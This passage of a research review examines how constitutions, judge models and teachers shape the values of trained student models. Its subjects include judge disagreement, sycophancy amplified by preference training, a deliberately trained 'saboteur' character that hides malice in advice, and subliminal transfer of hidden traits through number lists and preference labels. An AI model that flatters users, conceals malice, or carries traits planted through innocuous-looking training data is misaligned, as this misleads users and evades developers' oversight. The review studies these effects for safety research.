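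Kundu and colleagues tested how much detail a constitution needs. They trained one reward model on labels from principles against five specific traits, including a stated desire for power or self-preservation, and another on labels based only on the principle of doing what is best for humanity. At 175 billion parameters, the general model recognized the traits nearly as well as the specific one. Crowdworkers rated a student trained with the general model almost as harmless as a student trained under a more specific constitution, and the first student expressed less desire for power or survival.

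This result is impressive, but most of the values came from the judge's pretraining, because one sentence about humanity gives little guidance on medical advice or self-preservation. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the judge may favour perspectives that are common in its training data, and that this bias is hard to notice before the student is in use. More specific principles gave better control over particular harms.

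Detailed guidelines also helped in Redgate, Bean and Mahdi's *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback* (2024), but only with some skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a doctor, a patient and a critic who gave the doctor feedback after the first interview. Depending on the condition, the critic had a detailed guide to good communication with patients, a shorter guide to empathy, an instruction to address a doctor, or no guidelines. The doctor then interviewed the patient again, and 215 people compared the resulting conversations.

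| Skill | Result with the detailed guide |
|---|---|
| Building a relationship | Best of the four |
| Involving the patient in decisions | Best of the four |
| Responding to emotions | Best of the four |
| Gathering information | No clear difference |
| Providing information | No clear difference |
| Helping the patient manage treatment | Worse than the doctor instruction or no guidelines |

The raters' six questions came from the same framework as the detailed guide, which should have given the guide an advantage. Its failure on the practical skills is therefore more striking than its success on the emotional ones. Redgate and colleagues suggest that a model can sound caring by adding sensitive phrases, but needs to plan in order to manage an exchange of information. However, they used only two patient cases, with one final conversation per constitution for each. They also trained no student,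 since the critic's feedback only stayed in the doctor's prompt.

The wording of a principle can affect the judge and the student differently. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had Llama 3 8B choose between answers under each of 185 principles. The model's choices matched people's more often when the principle was positive ("most reliable") than when it was negative ("least unreliable"). But models fine-tuned on a constitution followed its negative principles better than its positive ones. So checking the judge's labels against people's choices is not enough to show which principles a student will learn. The paper also found that 15 of 58 principles were enough to maintain safety and reasoning scores.

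### Can instructions override the teacher's usual character?

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that a student can take on the values its teacher was told to apply, in *Open Character Training*. They wrote 11 constitutions of about ten statements each, for characters that included a loving assistant, a sarcastic one and a saboteur who hides malice in helpful advice. GLM 4.5 Air, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, wrote the chosen answers while playing the character. The student wrote the rejected answers without that instruction. After DPO on these pairs, the student trained on its own reflections and on conversations with itself.

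To measure character, Maiya and colleagues asked the students to adopt one of two traits without naming it, and had GLM guess which one they had chosen. The test covered about 150 traits and 25,000 responses. Training with the loving and humanity-focused constitutions made Llama 3.1 8B less likely to choose traits such as arrogance, while training with the saboteur constitution had roughly the opposite effect. So one teacher can train students with opposite characters, including one that most developers would try to prevent.

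The three students, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, also became more alike. The average correlation between their trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87. This doesn't show whether they were converging on the constitution or on GLM, because they had both in common. In the notation of DPO, with $c$ as the constitution, $\pi_T$ as the teacher and $\pi_S$ as the student, the difference that the student learns from has two parts:

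$$\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_S(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_T(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_S(y\mid x)}$$

The first term after the equals sign is the constitution's effect on the teacher. The last term is every other difference between GLM and the student, such as GLM's usual tone, politics or readiness to refuse. Having GLM also write the rejected answers, but without the constitution, would remove the last term. GLM was also the evaluator, which adds a risk of preference leakage.

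### Changing the judge but not the instructions

Judge models can label the same responses differently even when they apply the same constitution. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete OpenAI Model Spec and asked whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

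In one case, a model declined a user's request to rewrite a Holocaust survivor's account in youth slang and emojis. Gemini approved the refusal because the Model Spec allows an assistant to push back when a request seems to conflict with the user's interests. Claude judged it a violation because the Model Spec also allows users to have their own material transformed. A student trained on Gemini's verdicts would learn to refuse such requests, while one trained on Claude's would learn to help. No judge was always the stricter one, so a developer couldn't correct for this by making one judge more lenient.

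Zhang and colleagues designed their scenarios to bring values into conflict, whereas Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used ordinary preference data. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, they had six models apply one principle at a time to pairs of answers. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) divided the task further. Four judges labeled 2,400 legal answers separately for properties such as correctness and completeness, and a fixed procedure turned those labels into preferences.

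| Study | Task | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Apply the whole Model Spec to hard cases | 68–77% for each pair of judges |
| Clifford and colleagues | Apply one principle to two answers | 73% |
| *Building Legal Reward Models* | Label separate properties, then combine them by rule | 91.7% of preferences unchanged, 1.2% reversed |

The figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and measures differ, but they suggest that judges agree more when they have less to interpret. Clifford and colleagues' 73% agreement between models is also less worrying than it looks, because a model agreed with itself only 80.5% of the time. About 70% of the disagreement between models would therefore probably have occurred even with the same model. The rest may include consistent differences in how the models interpret a principle, which, unlike random errors, won't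 average out.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that detailed constitutions for separate categories of content, applied by panels of models, reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. Most of the remaining disagreement came from cases where more than one provision applied. Liao and colleagues found that judges became less consistent as the ruleset grew, but their judges received more rules at once, while these constitutions explained one category in depth. Judges probably work best with detailed rules when they see only those relevant to the case.

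### Values that come with the reward model

Even if every judge gave the same labels, a reward model trained on them could still have values that came from its pretrained base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, which psychologists call agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, or communion. Even when the same developer had trained two reward models on the same preferences, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the one built on Llama and "Love" for the one built on Gemma.

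The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed in how likely they were to produce these words. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on both, with identical data and settings, to see whether preference training removes the difference. On 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training but did not close after that. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs largely closed the gap, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many pairs. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap, though their training method may have helped preserve it.

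The experiment tested one-word answers and trained no students, so it doesn't show that a student of a Gemma-based reward model would give more weight to relationships. The evidence on politics and culture is also indirect. Christian and colleagues cite Fulay and colleagues, who found political bias in reward models but couldn't identify its source. Kyrychenko and colleagues cite a finding that a Claude model trained with Constitutional AI favoured Western views. That preference could have come from its constitution, its judge or its pretraining.

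A small bias in the scores can still matter, because training amplifies it. Suppose a student agrees with the user 20% of the time before training, and every answer that agrees scores 0.1 higher than every other answer. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the best possible student under the KL penalty agrees about 40% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that training harder increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting student's high-scoring answers. Because this depends on the starting student, the same judge can make one student more sycophantic than another.

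### Learning flattery from a rubric

A developer can also introduce such a leaning by accident, with well-meant instructions. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) selected 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge reward flattery, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, they compared a grading rubric that emphasized it with one that suppressed it, and trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO. They counted only inappropriate agreement, such as confirming a false claim, as sycophancy.

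After 1,000 steps, the students trained with the emphasizing rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressing ones. This effect is modest, given that the values were chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the choice of answer writers changed sycophancy far more, though they measured it differently and used a larger student. A judge's rubric is therefore a plausible source of sycophancy, but probably not the main one.

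### Checking a judge before training on it

Comparing a judge's choices with people's can reveal its leanings, but the result depends on which people are chosen. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human preferences. When a user made a false moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, the more agreeable answer was preferred 2.3 points less often. A judge that matched the Arena votes perfectly would reward flattery in such cases. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that three judges all agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts, but couldn't establish why.

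A single accuracy figure may also not show what a judge favours. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of the four judges it compared preferred longer answers, all except a Skywork reward model.

*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) shows that a judge can pass a check and still cause problems. The small project aimed to make a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's Chinese essays sound less like machine writing. An early attempt scored texts by how closely a synthetic reading of them resembled human speech. The scores improved, but in blind comparisons a person preferred the higher-scoring text in only 8 of 16 pairs. With so few pairs, the test could detect only a preference of about 85% or more.

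Qian then required a judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, to pass a test on pairs with known answers before it labeled any training data. It got all 16 pairs right, which is still compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%. An earlier pilot judge had recognized 22 of 24 single texts and all 24 pairs, while the human rater's best result on that material was 75%. The test calibrated the judge against known answers rather than people's preferences, and Qian acknowledges that the link between the two is unconfirmed.

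The judge compared 382 pairs twice, with the order reversed, and gave the same verdict both times on 307. Qian used 240 of these for training and kept 67 for testing. After DPO on the first 89 pairs, the student won 18 of 24 comparisons with the model before DPO, lost 2 and tied 4, under the same judging procedure. But when Qian trained on all 240, the median essay shrank to 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. The judge had chosen the shorter text in 68% of the consistent pairs.

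Adding a weak SFT term on the chosen answers raised the median length to 156 characters, still below the 237 before training, and kept most of the improvement in style. The known-answer test couldn't have revealed the problem, because it checked whether the judge recognized machine-like writing, not what else the judge preferred. Counting how often the shorter text won would have revealed it before training. A developer could also count how often the judge prefers text that agrees with the user, refuses a request or leans one way politically.

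### Does a good constitution make teachers interchangeable?

On present evidence, instructions to the teacher do not fully determine the values a student takes on. Precise instructions can bring judges' labels close together on narrow tasks, as in the legal experiment, and can give students very different characters. But even capable judges interpret a long, public and carefully written specification differently in hard cases, and a reward model can keep some values from its base model regardless of the labels it is trained on.

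A direct test would cross constitutions with judges. Here are invented sycophancy rates, in percent, for students of three judges:

| Judge | No constitution | Constitution X | Constitution Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 28 | 13 | 20 |

Both constitutions lower the average from 20% to 12%, so a study with only judge B would find them equally good. Only constitution X makes the judges nearly interchangeable. The share of the judges' differences that remains under constitution $c$ is

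$$R_c=\frac{\text{Var}_j(s_{jc})-\sigma^2}{\text{Var}_j(s_{j0})-\sigma^2}$$

where $s_{jc}$ is the score of judge $j$'s student, $s_{j0}$ is the score without a constitution and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between repeated runs. If repeated runs vary by 1 point, $R$ is 0 for X and 1 for Y.

An actual experiment might use judges from three developers and compare no constitution, a single general principle and a detailed list. Five runs of each combination would require 45 students, trained from the same starting model on the same answer pairs. A model from a fourth developer should evaluate the students, with people checking a sample of its judgments. The analysis should separate prompts where the principles agree, conflict or don't apply, since a constitution could make the judges interchangeable where its principles agree but still leave the decision to the judge where they conflict or don't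 apply.

Comparing the judges' labels would take much less compute than training 45 students, but it wouldn't answer the question. Two judges that disagree on only a few percent of the pairs may still train different students if those are all the pairs in which the user wants to be told they are right.

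## Can a judge pass on traits that the text it scores never mentions?

In small experiments, a judge can pass on traits that the text it scores never mentions, but the effects are weak and depend heavily on whether the judge and the student share a base model. A developer can discover a judge's preference for short or flattering answers by counting what it chooses. In the experiments below, the text has no such feature to count, because the student writes only numbers or invented words. The judge has a favourite animal, and the researchers check whether the student's preferences shift towards the same animal.

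### Traits in a teacher's numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first showed this kind of transfer in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), with a teacher that wrote the training data instead of judging it. In one experiment, they gave the teacher a system prompt saying that it loved cats, then had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a student on the rest by SFT. The student never saw the system prompt, but after training it was more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

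Training on numbers could change a model's answers about animals even if the teacher had no favourite, so the student was compared with a control student trained on numbers from such a teacher. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5 7B it appeared only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and the student had the same base model.

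Cloud and colleagues explain this by the shared starting weights. Suppose the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0+\varepsilon v$, where $v$ is the direction in which the teacher's own training moved it. On any prompt $x$, their outputs differ by about $\varepsilon J_x v$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how the outputs respond to each weight. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

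$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\varepsilon\,J_x^{\top}J_x\,v,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J_x v\rVert^2\ \ge 0$$

with $\eta$ as the learning rate. The result can't be negative, whatever the prompt is about. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, and those weights also determine what the teacher says about cats.

The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because making the student's numbers more like the teacher's needn't make its answers about animals more like the teacher's too. Even with shared weights, the argument covers only one small training step. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. A system prompt doesn't change them, so the argument applies to a prompted teacher only by analogy.

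### A judge that only labels the numbers

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, let the student write the numbers and gave the trait to the judge. Both were copies of Qwen2.5 7B. The student had no favourite animal and wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge then scored each continuation $y$ twice, once with a system prompt about loving the animal and once with a neutral prompt:

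$$\Delta s(y)=\log p_J(y\mid x,\text{animal prompt})-\log p_J(y\mid x,\text{neutral prompt})$$

The continuation with the highest $\Delta s$ became the chosen answer and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. Subtracting the neutral score matters because a model gives some sequences much higher probability than others for reasons unrelated to animals. Suppose the cat-loving judge gives two sequences log-probabilities of −20.0 and −18.0, and the neutral judge gives them −20.4 and −18.1. The second sequence is more probable under both prompts, but the cat prompt raises the log-probability of the first by 0.4 and the second by only 0.1, so the first is chosen.

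A judge's choices carry much less information than a teacher's text. Magistrali and colleagues put it at one bit per pair, compared with hundreds of bits in a written answer. The judge also decides which two of the five continuations form the pair, so there are 20 possible outcomes, or about 4.3 bits per prompt.

Magistrali and colleagues trained one student on the labels and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. If the labels carry the trait, the two students should move in opposite directions, whereas they would move in the same direction if DPO on number sequences made a model fonder of cats regardless of the labels. The student with swapped labels is also a cleaner comparison than the control student, whose labels favoured the sequence that was more probable under the neutral judge and so taught it something else.

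The researchers asked the students 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about their favourite animal and calculated a preference score from the probabilities of the five options. The table shows the change in this score relative to the control. For comparison, the second column gives the results for Cloud and colleagues' students, which learned from a teacher's own numbers.

| Animal | SFT on a teacher's numbers | DPO on the judge's labels | DPO on swapped labels | Gap between the two DPO students | Gap after a second round |
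|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +6.5 | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Lion | +1.4 | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | +4.6 | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The cat and lion students moved in opposite directions, as expected, but the panda students hardly moved. Magistrali and colleagues suggest that the judge had a weaker preference for pandas, but leave the question open. They also report larger effects for cats and lions than in Cloud and colleagues' setup, but they measure the gap between two students pushed in opposite directions, whereas the effect in that setup is the shift of a single student. When both are measured as a shift from the control, the labels had less effect than a teacher's numbers did for cats, and more for lions.

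In the second round, the trained students wrote new numbers, the judge labeled them, and training continued. With SFT on the chosen sequences, the gaps grew from 1.2 to 1.9 for cats, 2.3 to 3.7 for lions and 1.4 to 1.9 for pandas. With DPO, all three gaps shrank. The claim in the paper's abstract that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds is true only of SFT, where the effects were small.

The results were much less clear when the judge had to name its choice, as judges normally do. Magistrali and colleagues showed it two sequences and asked which better reflected its "inner preferences". They trained one student on its answers and another on the swapped answers. The first student should have had the stronger preference for the animal on most of the 50 questions, but it did on only 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. They read this as robustness, but 0 out of 50 means that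 the student with swapped labels had the stronger preference for cats every time. The labels may have had an effect in the wrong direction, or the two training runs may have differed by chance. The published error margins cover only the choice of questions, so they can't show which explanation is right.

### A judge that scores during reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's full score as the reward in GRPO, because few developers would subtract a neutral judge's score unless they wanted to isolate a trait. Their students were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, given a favourite animal through either a system prompt or fine-tuning. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists of either invented words or numbers such as 3.47. The judge's score for a list was the total log-probability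 it assigned to the list.

Training changes a student's answers about animals even without a favourite in the judge, so Kim and Choi always trained two students from the same weights and prompts. One had a judge that preferred sloths, for example, and the other had a judge that preferred lemurs. For each student, $B$ is the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over 40 test items. The transfer is half the difference between the two students' changes:

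$$S=\tfrac12\big(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}}-\Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\big)$$

In one set of eight such pairs, $B$ fell by 0.59 with the sloth judge and by 0.77 with the lemur judge, so $S$ was about 0.09. Both students' preference for sloths fell, but it fell less in the sloth judge's student. A developer who trained only that student would see only the drop.

Kim and Choi combined two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 cells. They dropped two cells because too few of the untrained student's lists followed the required format, and ran 8 to 28 pairs of students in each of the rest. Seventeen cells showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that about one in twenty of these findings should be false. One more met the paper's own criterion of 10%. The transfer was in the judge's direction in all 18, and six of those cells used only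 numbers.

The effects are small. The average $S$ across the 18 cells was 0.035, which means the odds of one animal's name over the other's differed by about 7% between the two students. The results also vary so much with the random seed that we can learn almost nothing about a cell from a single pair of runs.

Kim and Choi tested whether the trait passes through the scores by having both judges score every list in two of the cells and giving both students the average. This removed only the part of the reward that differed between the judges. Transfer fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, although the students changed as much overall as before. Replacing the eight scores in each group with their ranks had no detectable effect on transfer, so a developer couldn't remove the trait by keeping only the order of the answers.

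### From the judge's scores to the student's answers

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, each of which can fail.

The first is emission, which means the trait has to show up in the judge's scores. Kim and Choi checked whether judges with different favourites disagreed more than judges with the same favourite but different prompts or fine-tuning seeds. They did in 45 of the 46 cells. With invented words, judges preferred lists containing letters from their favourite animal's name. With numbers, each animal's prompt made the judge favour either larger or smaller ones, and the direction was unrelated to the animal's size.

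These biases come mostly from the animal's name being in the prompt, not from the attitude towards it. The judge kept most of its preferences for number size when its prompt began "You hate" instead of "You love". Kim and Choi compared the prompts in six cells. Students moved towards the animal in five of them with "love", three with "hate" and two when the prompt said the judge had "read about" the animal. Calling the result a transferred preference is therefore partly misleading.

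The second stage is absorption, which depends on whether the judge favours lists that happen to move the student towards the animal. For the first training step, this gives

$$\Delta S\approx\eta\sum_i d(y_i)\,k(y_i)$$

where $d(y_i)$ is half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores for list $y_i$. The factor $k(y_i)$ measures how much more probable the list becomes when the student's weights move towards a stronger preference for the first animal. Here is an invented example with four lists and two pairs of judges:

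| List | $k$ | $d$, first pair of judges | $d$, second pair of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| B | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| C | +1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of $d\times k$ | | 0.4 | 0 |

The judges disagree equally strongly in both pairs, but only the first pair's scores push the student towards the animal. Absorption is the correlation between $d$ and $k$ over the student's lists before training.

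The third stage, transfer, depends on whether the push accumulates over 80 training steps. The student's lists change as it learns, and the match between $d$ and $k$ can weaken or reverse. The cell with the highest absorption showed no clear transfer, while others developed a match that was absent at the start. Across 35 cells, absorption averaged over several versions of the judge correlated with transfer at 0.49. The relationship is real but too weak for screening. A rule based on absorption correctly predicted whether transfer would be established in 57% of cells, while always predicting "no" would have been right in 61%.

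A higher probability for "sloth" in a fixed sentence doesn't always change the answer the student writes. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 experimental conditions. In two, the share of answers naming the judge's animal rose by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points, but neither change remained significant after correction for 12 tests.

### Judges built on other models

No cell met the criterion when the judge came from the other model family. Kim and Choi had Qwen3 1.7B score the Llama student's lists and Llama 3.2 1B score the Qwen student's, and also tried larger judges from both families. The middle column of the table shows the correlation between each judge's trait-related scores and those of a judge built on the student's own starting model.

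| Judge | Correlation | Cells with transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own starting model | 1 | 18 of 46 |
| Similar size, other family | 0.02–0.04 | 0 of 46 |
| 8 billion parameters, same family | 0.01–0.12 | 0 of 8 |
| 8 billion parameters, other family | 0.02–0.12 | 0 of 8 |

The trait was about as clear in the other judges' scores, and the students changed about as much overall. But each model associated the trait with different lists, as the second pair of judges does in the invented example. The larger judges from the student's own family did no better than those from the other family, although Kim and Choi trained students with them in only eight cells.

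The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Kim and Choi used only eight pairs of students per cell with the other family's judges, whereas every established cell in the main experiment had at least 16. Pooling the cells gives a fairer estimate. The average transfer was 0.016 with the student's own model as judge and 0.002 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.005) with the other family's. Using a judge from another family therefore removed most of the effect, but the data are compatible with up to about a third of it remaining.

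A shared base model isn't enough for a judge to pass on a trait either. Kim and Choi fine-tuned some judges on comparisons that named both animals in the same words, so that only the preference differed. These judges showed the intended preference on new comparisons, but their students' preferences didn't shift towards that animal.

### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

A favourite animal is a harmless trait, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges whose system prompts said they loved being rude, harsh or persuasive. In the comparison runs, the prompts said the judges loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. The experiment had 12 cells, with 40 pairs of students in each.

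By the end of training, students in six cells described their own manner differently. Their descriptions moved towards the judge's trait in four cells and away from it in two. The clearest shift was in the Qwen student that wrote invented words for the harsh judge.

Kim and Choi also used the probabilities a student gave two descriptions to work out which it would choose. These implied choices shifted toward the judge's trait in three cells, all with the Qwen student, by at most about one percentage point. In two other cells they shifted away from it, by up to 0.8 points. When a rude judge scored number lists, Qwen's description of itself became more polite, but its implied choices became slightly ruder.

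Kim and Choi call this a safety risk in standard GRPO. The experiment shows that an unwanted trait can affect a student through text that never mentions it, but not that the student would treat users rudely. The researchers measured how students described themselves, not how they replied to ordinary requests. The direction of the effect was also too unreliable to predict how a given judge would influence a student.

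### Is it an artifact of low-rank training?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the original effect depends on a particular way of training. LoRA keeps each weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction to it,

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $\alpha$ scales the correction and the rank $r$ limits how complex it can be. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts about 66,000.

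Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher's numbers at many ranks, mainly with Qwen2.5 7B. Without training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about its favourite animal. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, the share was 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the one for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all. With full training, the effect disappeared. They suggest that at some ranks, the easiest way for the model to reproduce the teacher's numbers is to take on the preference behind them.

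The system prompt mattered just as much. The table gives the share of answers at rank 32 that mentioned wolves. The Qwen and ChatGPT prompts identified the model as Qwen and ChatGPT, respectively.

| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

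Within each column, the two students tested with a prompt they hadn't trained with gave almost the same results. So the trait appeared mostly when the test repeated the training prompt. Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to the word "Qwen" in that prompt. When they applied the LoRA correction only at that word, most of the effect returned. This makes the trait fragile, but a tester could also miss it by using a different system prompt from the one in the finished product.

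The objection's scope depends on how each study trained its student. It applies fully to Cloud and colleagues' open models, which they trained using LoRA at rank 8. But their strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the method it uses. Magistrali and colleagues don't say whether they used LoRA, so their results could have the same explanation.

Kim and Choi probably trained all the student's weights. In one test they froze the output weights of a single neuron while the rest of the student kept learning, which would make little sense with LoRA because LoRA already freezes the original weights. If so, low rank can't explain their result. The part of the objection about prompts could still apply, since all of a student's conversations share some formatting. Much of the absorption in their cells ran through the student's processing of the first token,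 which resembles what Nief and colleagues found. But transfer continued when Kim and Choi blocked that path during training.

Even if the effect required low-rank training, it would still matter to some developers. Nief and colleagues point out that LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services.

### A student may pick up a neighbouring trait

The studies so far mostly tested whether the student acquired the teacher's exact trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured related traits as well. They gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals, trained students on the teachers' numbers or other unrelated data, and measured how the probability of all 30 possible answers changed:

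$$SL(z,z')=\mathbb{E}_q\,\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z'\mid q)}$$

Here $z$ is the teacher's trait, $z'$ is a possible answer and $q$ is a question such as "What's your favorite color?". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait, and in 508 of the 900 that answer came from the same group, such as another shade of red. A teacher with a preference for vermilion raised the log-probability of "red" by 10.9 and "scarlet" by 6.2 but that of "vermilion" by only 0.16, so a test for vermilion alone would have found almost no effect.

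Training also had a large general effect. Before training, the model chose blue 88.5% of the time. Early in training, blue became less likely with 29 of the 30 colour teachers, so most of that drop was unrelated to the teacher's favourite colour. Kim and Choi removed this kind of shared change by training students in pairs.

Zhao and Zhong could partly predict which answers would gain. They measured how a teacher's prompt changed the model's internal activations, added that change to an untrained student, and recorded its effect on each answer. Across 12 settings, the correlation between this effect and the actual transfer ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. This method could help identify which neighbouring traits to test for.

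The experiments used LoRA at rank 8 and teachers with the same base model as their students, so Nief and colleagues' objection applies to them fully. They also involved no judge. It is therefore an open question whether a harsh judge would produce a student that is cold or impatient instead of harsh. Kim and Choi's check on other animals gives some reason to doubt that it would. In the cell they describe in most detail, "warbler" was the only one of 12 names that moved in the expected direction, though those 12 animals were less closely related to each other than shades of red are.

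### How much of this applies to real training?

The judges in these experiments scored text by the probability they assigned to it, whereas most real judges write a verdict. When Magistrali and colleagues asked the judge for a choice instead, the trait no longer transferred reliably. A judge that rates an answer from 1 to 10 or checks it against a rubric is focused on the task, and its rating contains less information about the text than a log-probability does.

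Some methods used in practice also rely on log-probabilities. On-policy distillation uses one for every token, which gives a trait more chances to pass to the student than one score per answer does. Kim and Choi cite work in which a misaligned teacher's trait transferred this way. Tao and Li's small judges scored replies by a difference in log-probability, much as Magistrali and colleagues' judge did. In one case, the judge and the student were the same model. The conditions for hidden transfer can therefore arise unintentionally, though nobody has tested for it in that setup.

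The experiments with judges also tested only students with 1 to 7 billion parameters, trained on nearly meaningless data. In ordinary training, good and bad answers differ much more than two lists of numbers do, and this larger difference probably masks most of a hidden trait's effect. Even with invented words and numbers, Kim and Choi found that the trait accounted for only 0.4–4% of the judges' total effect on the student. No study has shown whether whatever effect remains shrinks or grows in larger models.

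Visible biases have produced much larger changes. For example, the essays of Qian's student model became shorter, and Olmo 3 became sycophantic during preference training. A developer with limited time should look for visible biases first.

### What a teacher from another family would change

Kim and Choi's results suggest that a judge from another family would stop most of the transfer that depends on quirks of the student's weights. This transfer probably depends on whether the judge and student share a starting model, not on whether they share a brand. A larger judge from the student's family passed on traits no better than a judge from another family, and models with different names, such as Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, can share a starting model. Developers should therefore check which base model a judge comes from.

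Using a judge with a different base model from the student's does not prevent transfer when the trait is tied to something all models respond to. Judges from both model families preferred invented words containing letters from their animal's name, and this shared preference predicted the little transfer that remained in the Qwen student's word lists. A different base model also does not protect against visible biases that most models share, such as the preference for putting advertisements last.

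A student can also pick up traits from the model that writes its training answers, even if the two belong to different families. Olmo 3, for example, learned its sycophancy from pairs of Qwen3 answers. Ordinary answers have a tone and a way of treating the reader, and a student can generalize from those without sharing weights with the model that wrote them.

Changing the judge's family may also make training less effective, since *RewardBench 2* found that reward models worked better in reinforcement learning when they shared a lineage with the student. Developers who want to keep a judge from the student's family might benefit from using several versions of it. When Kim and Choi fine-tuned eight judges to prefer the same animal, using different random seeds, and had them score Llama's number lists, the hidden push varied in strength and even in direction. Its average across the eight judges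 was close to zero. Rewording the judge's system prompt would probably help less, because the differently worded judges mostly agreed on which lists to favour.
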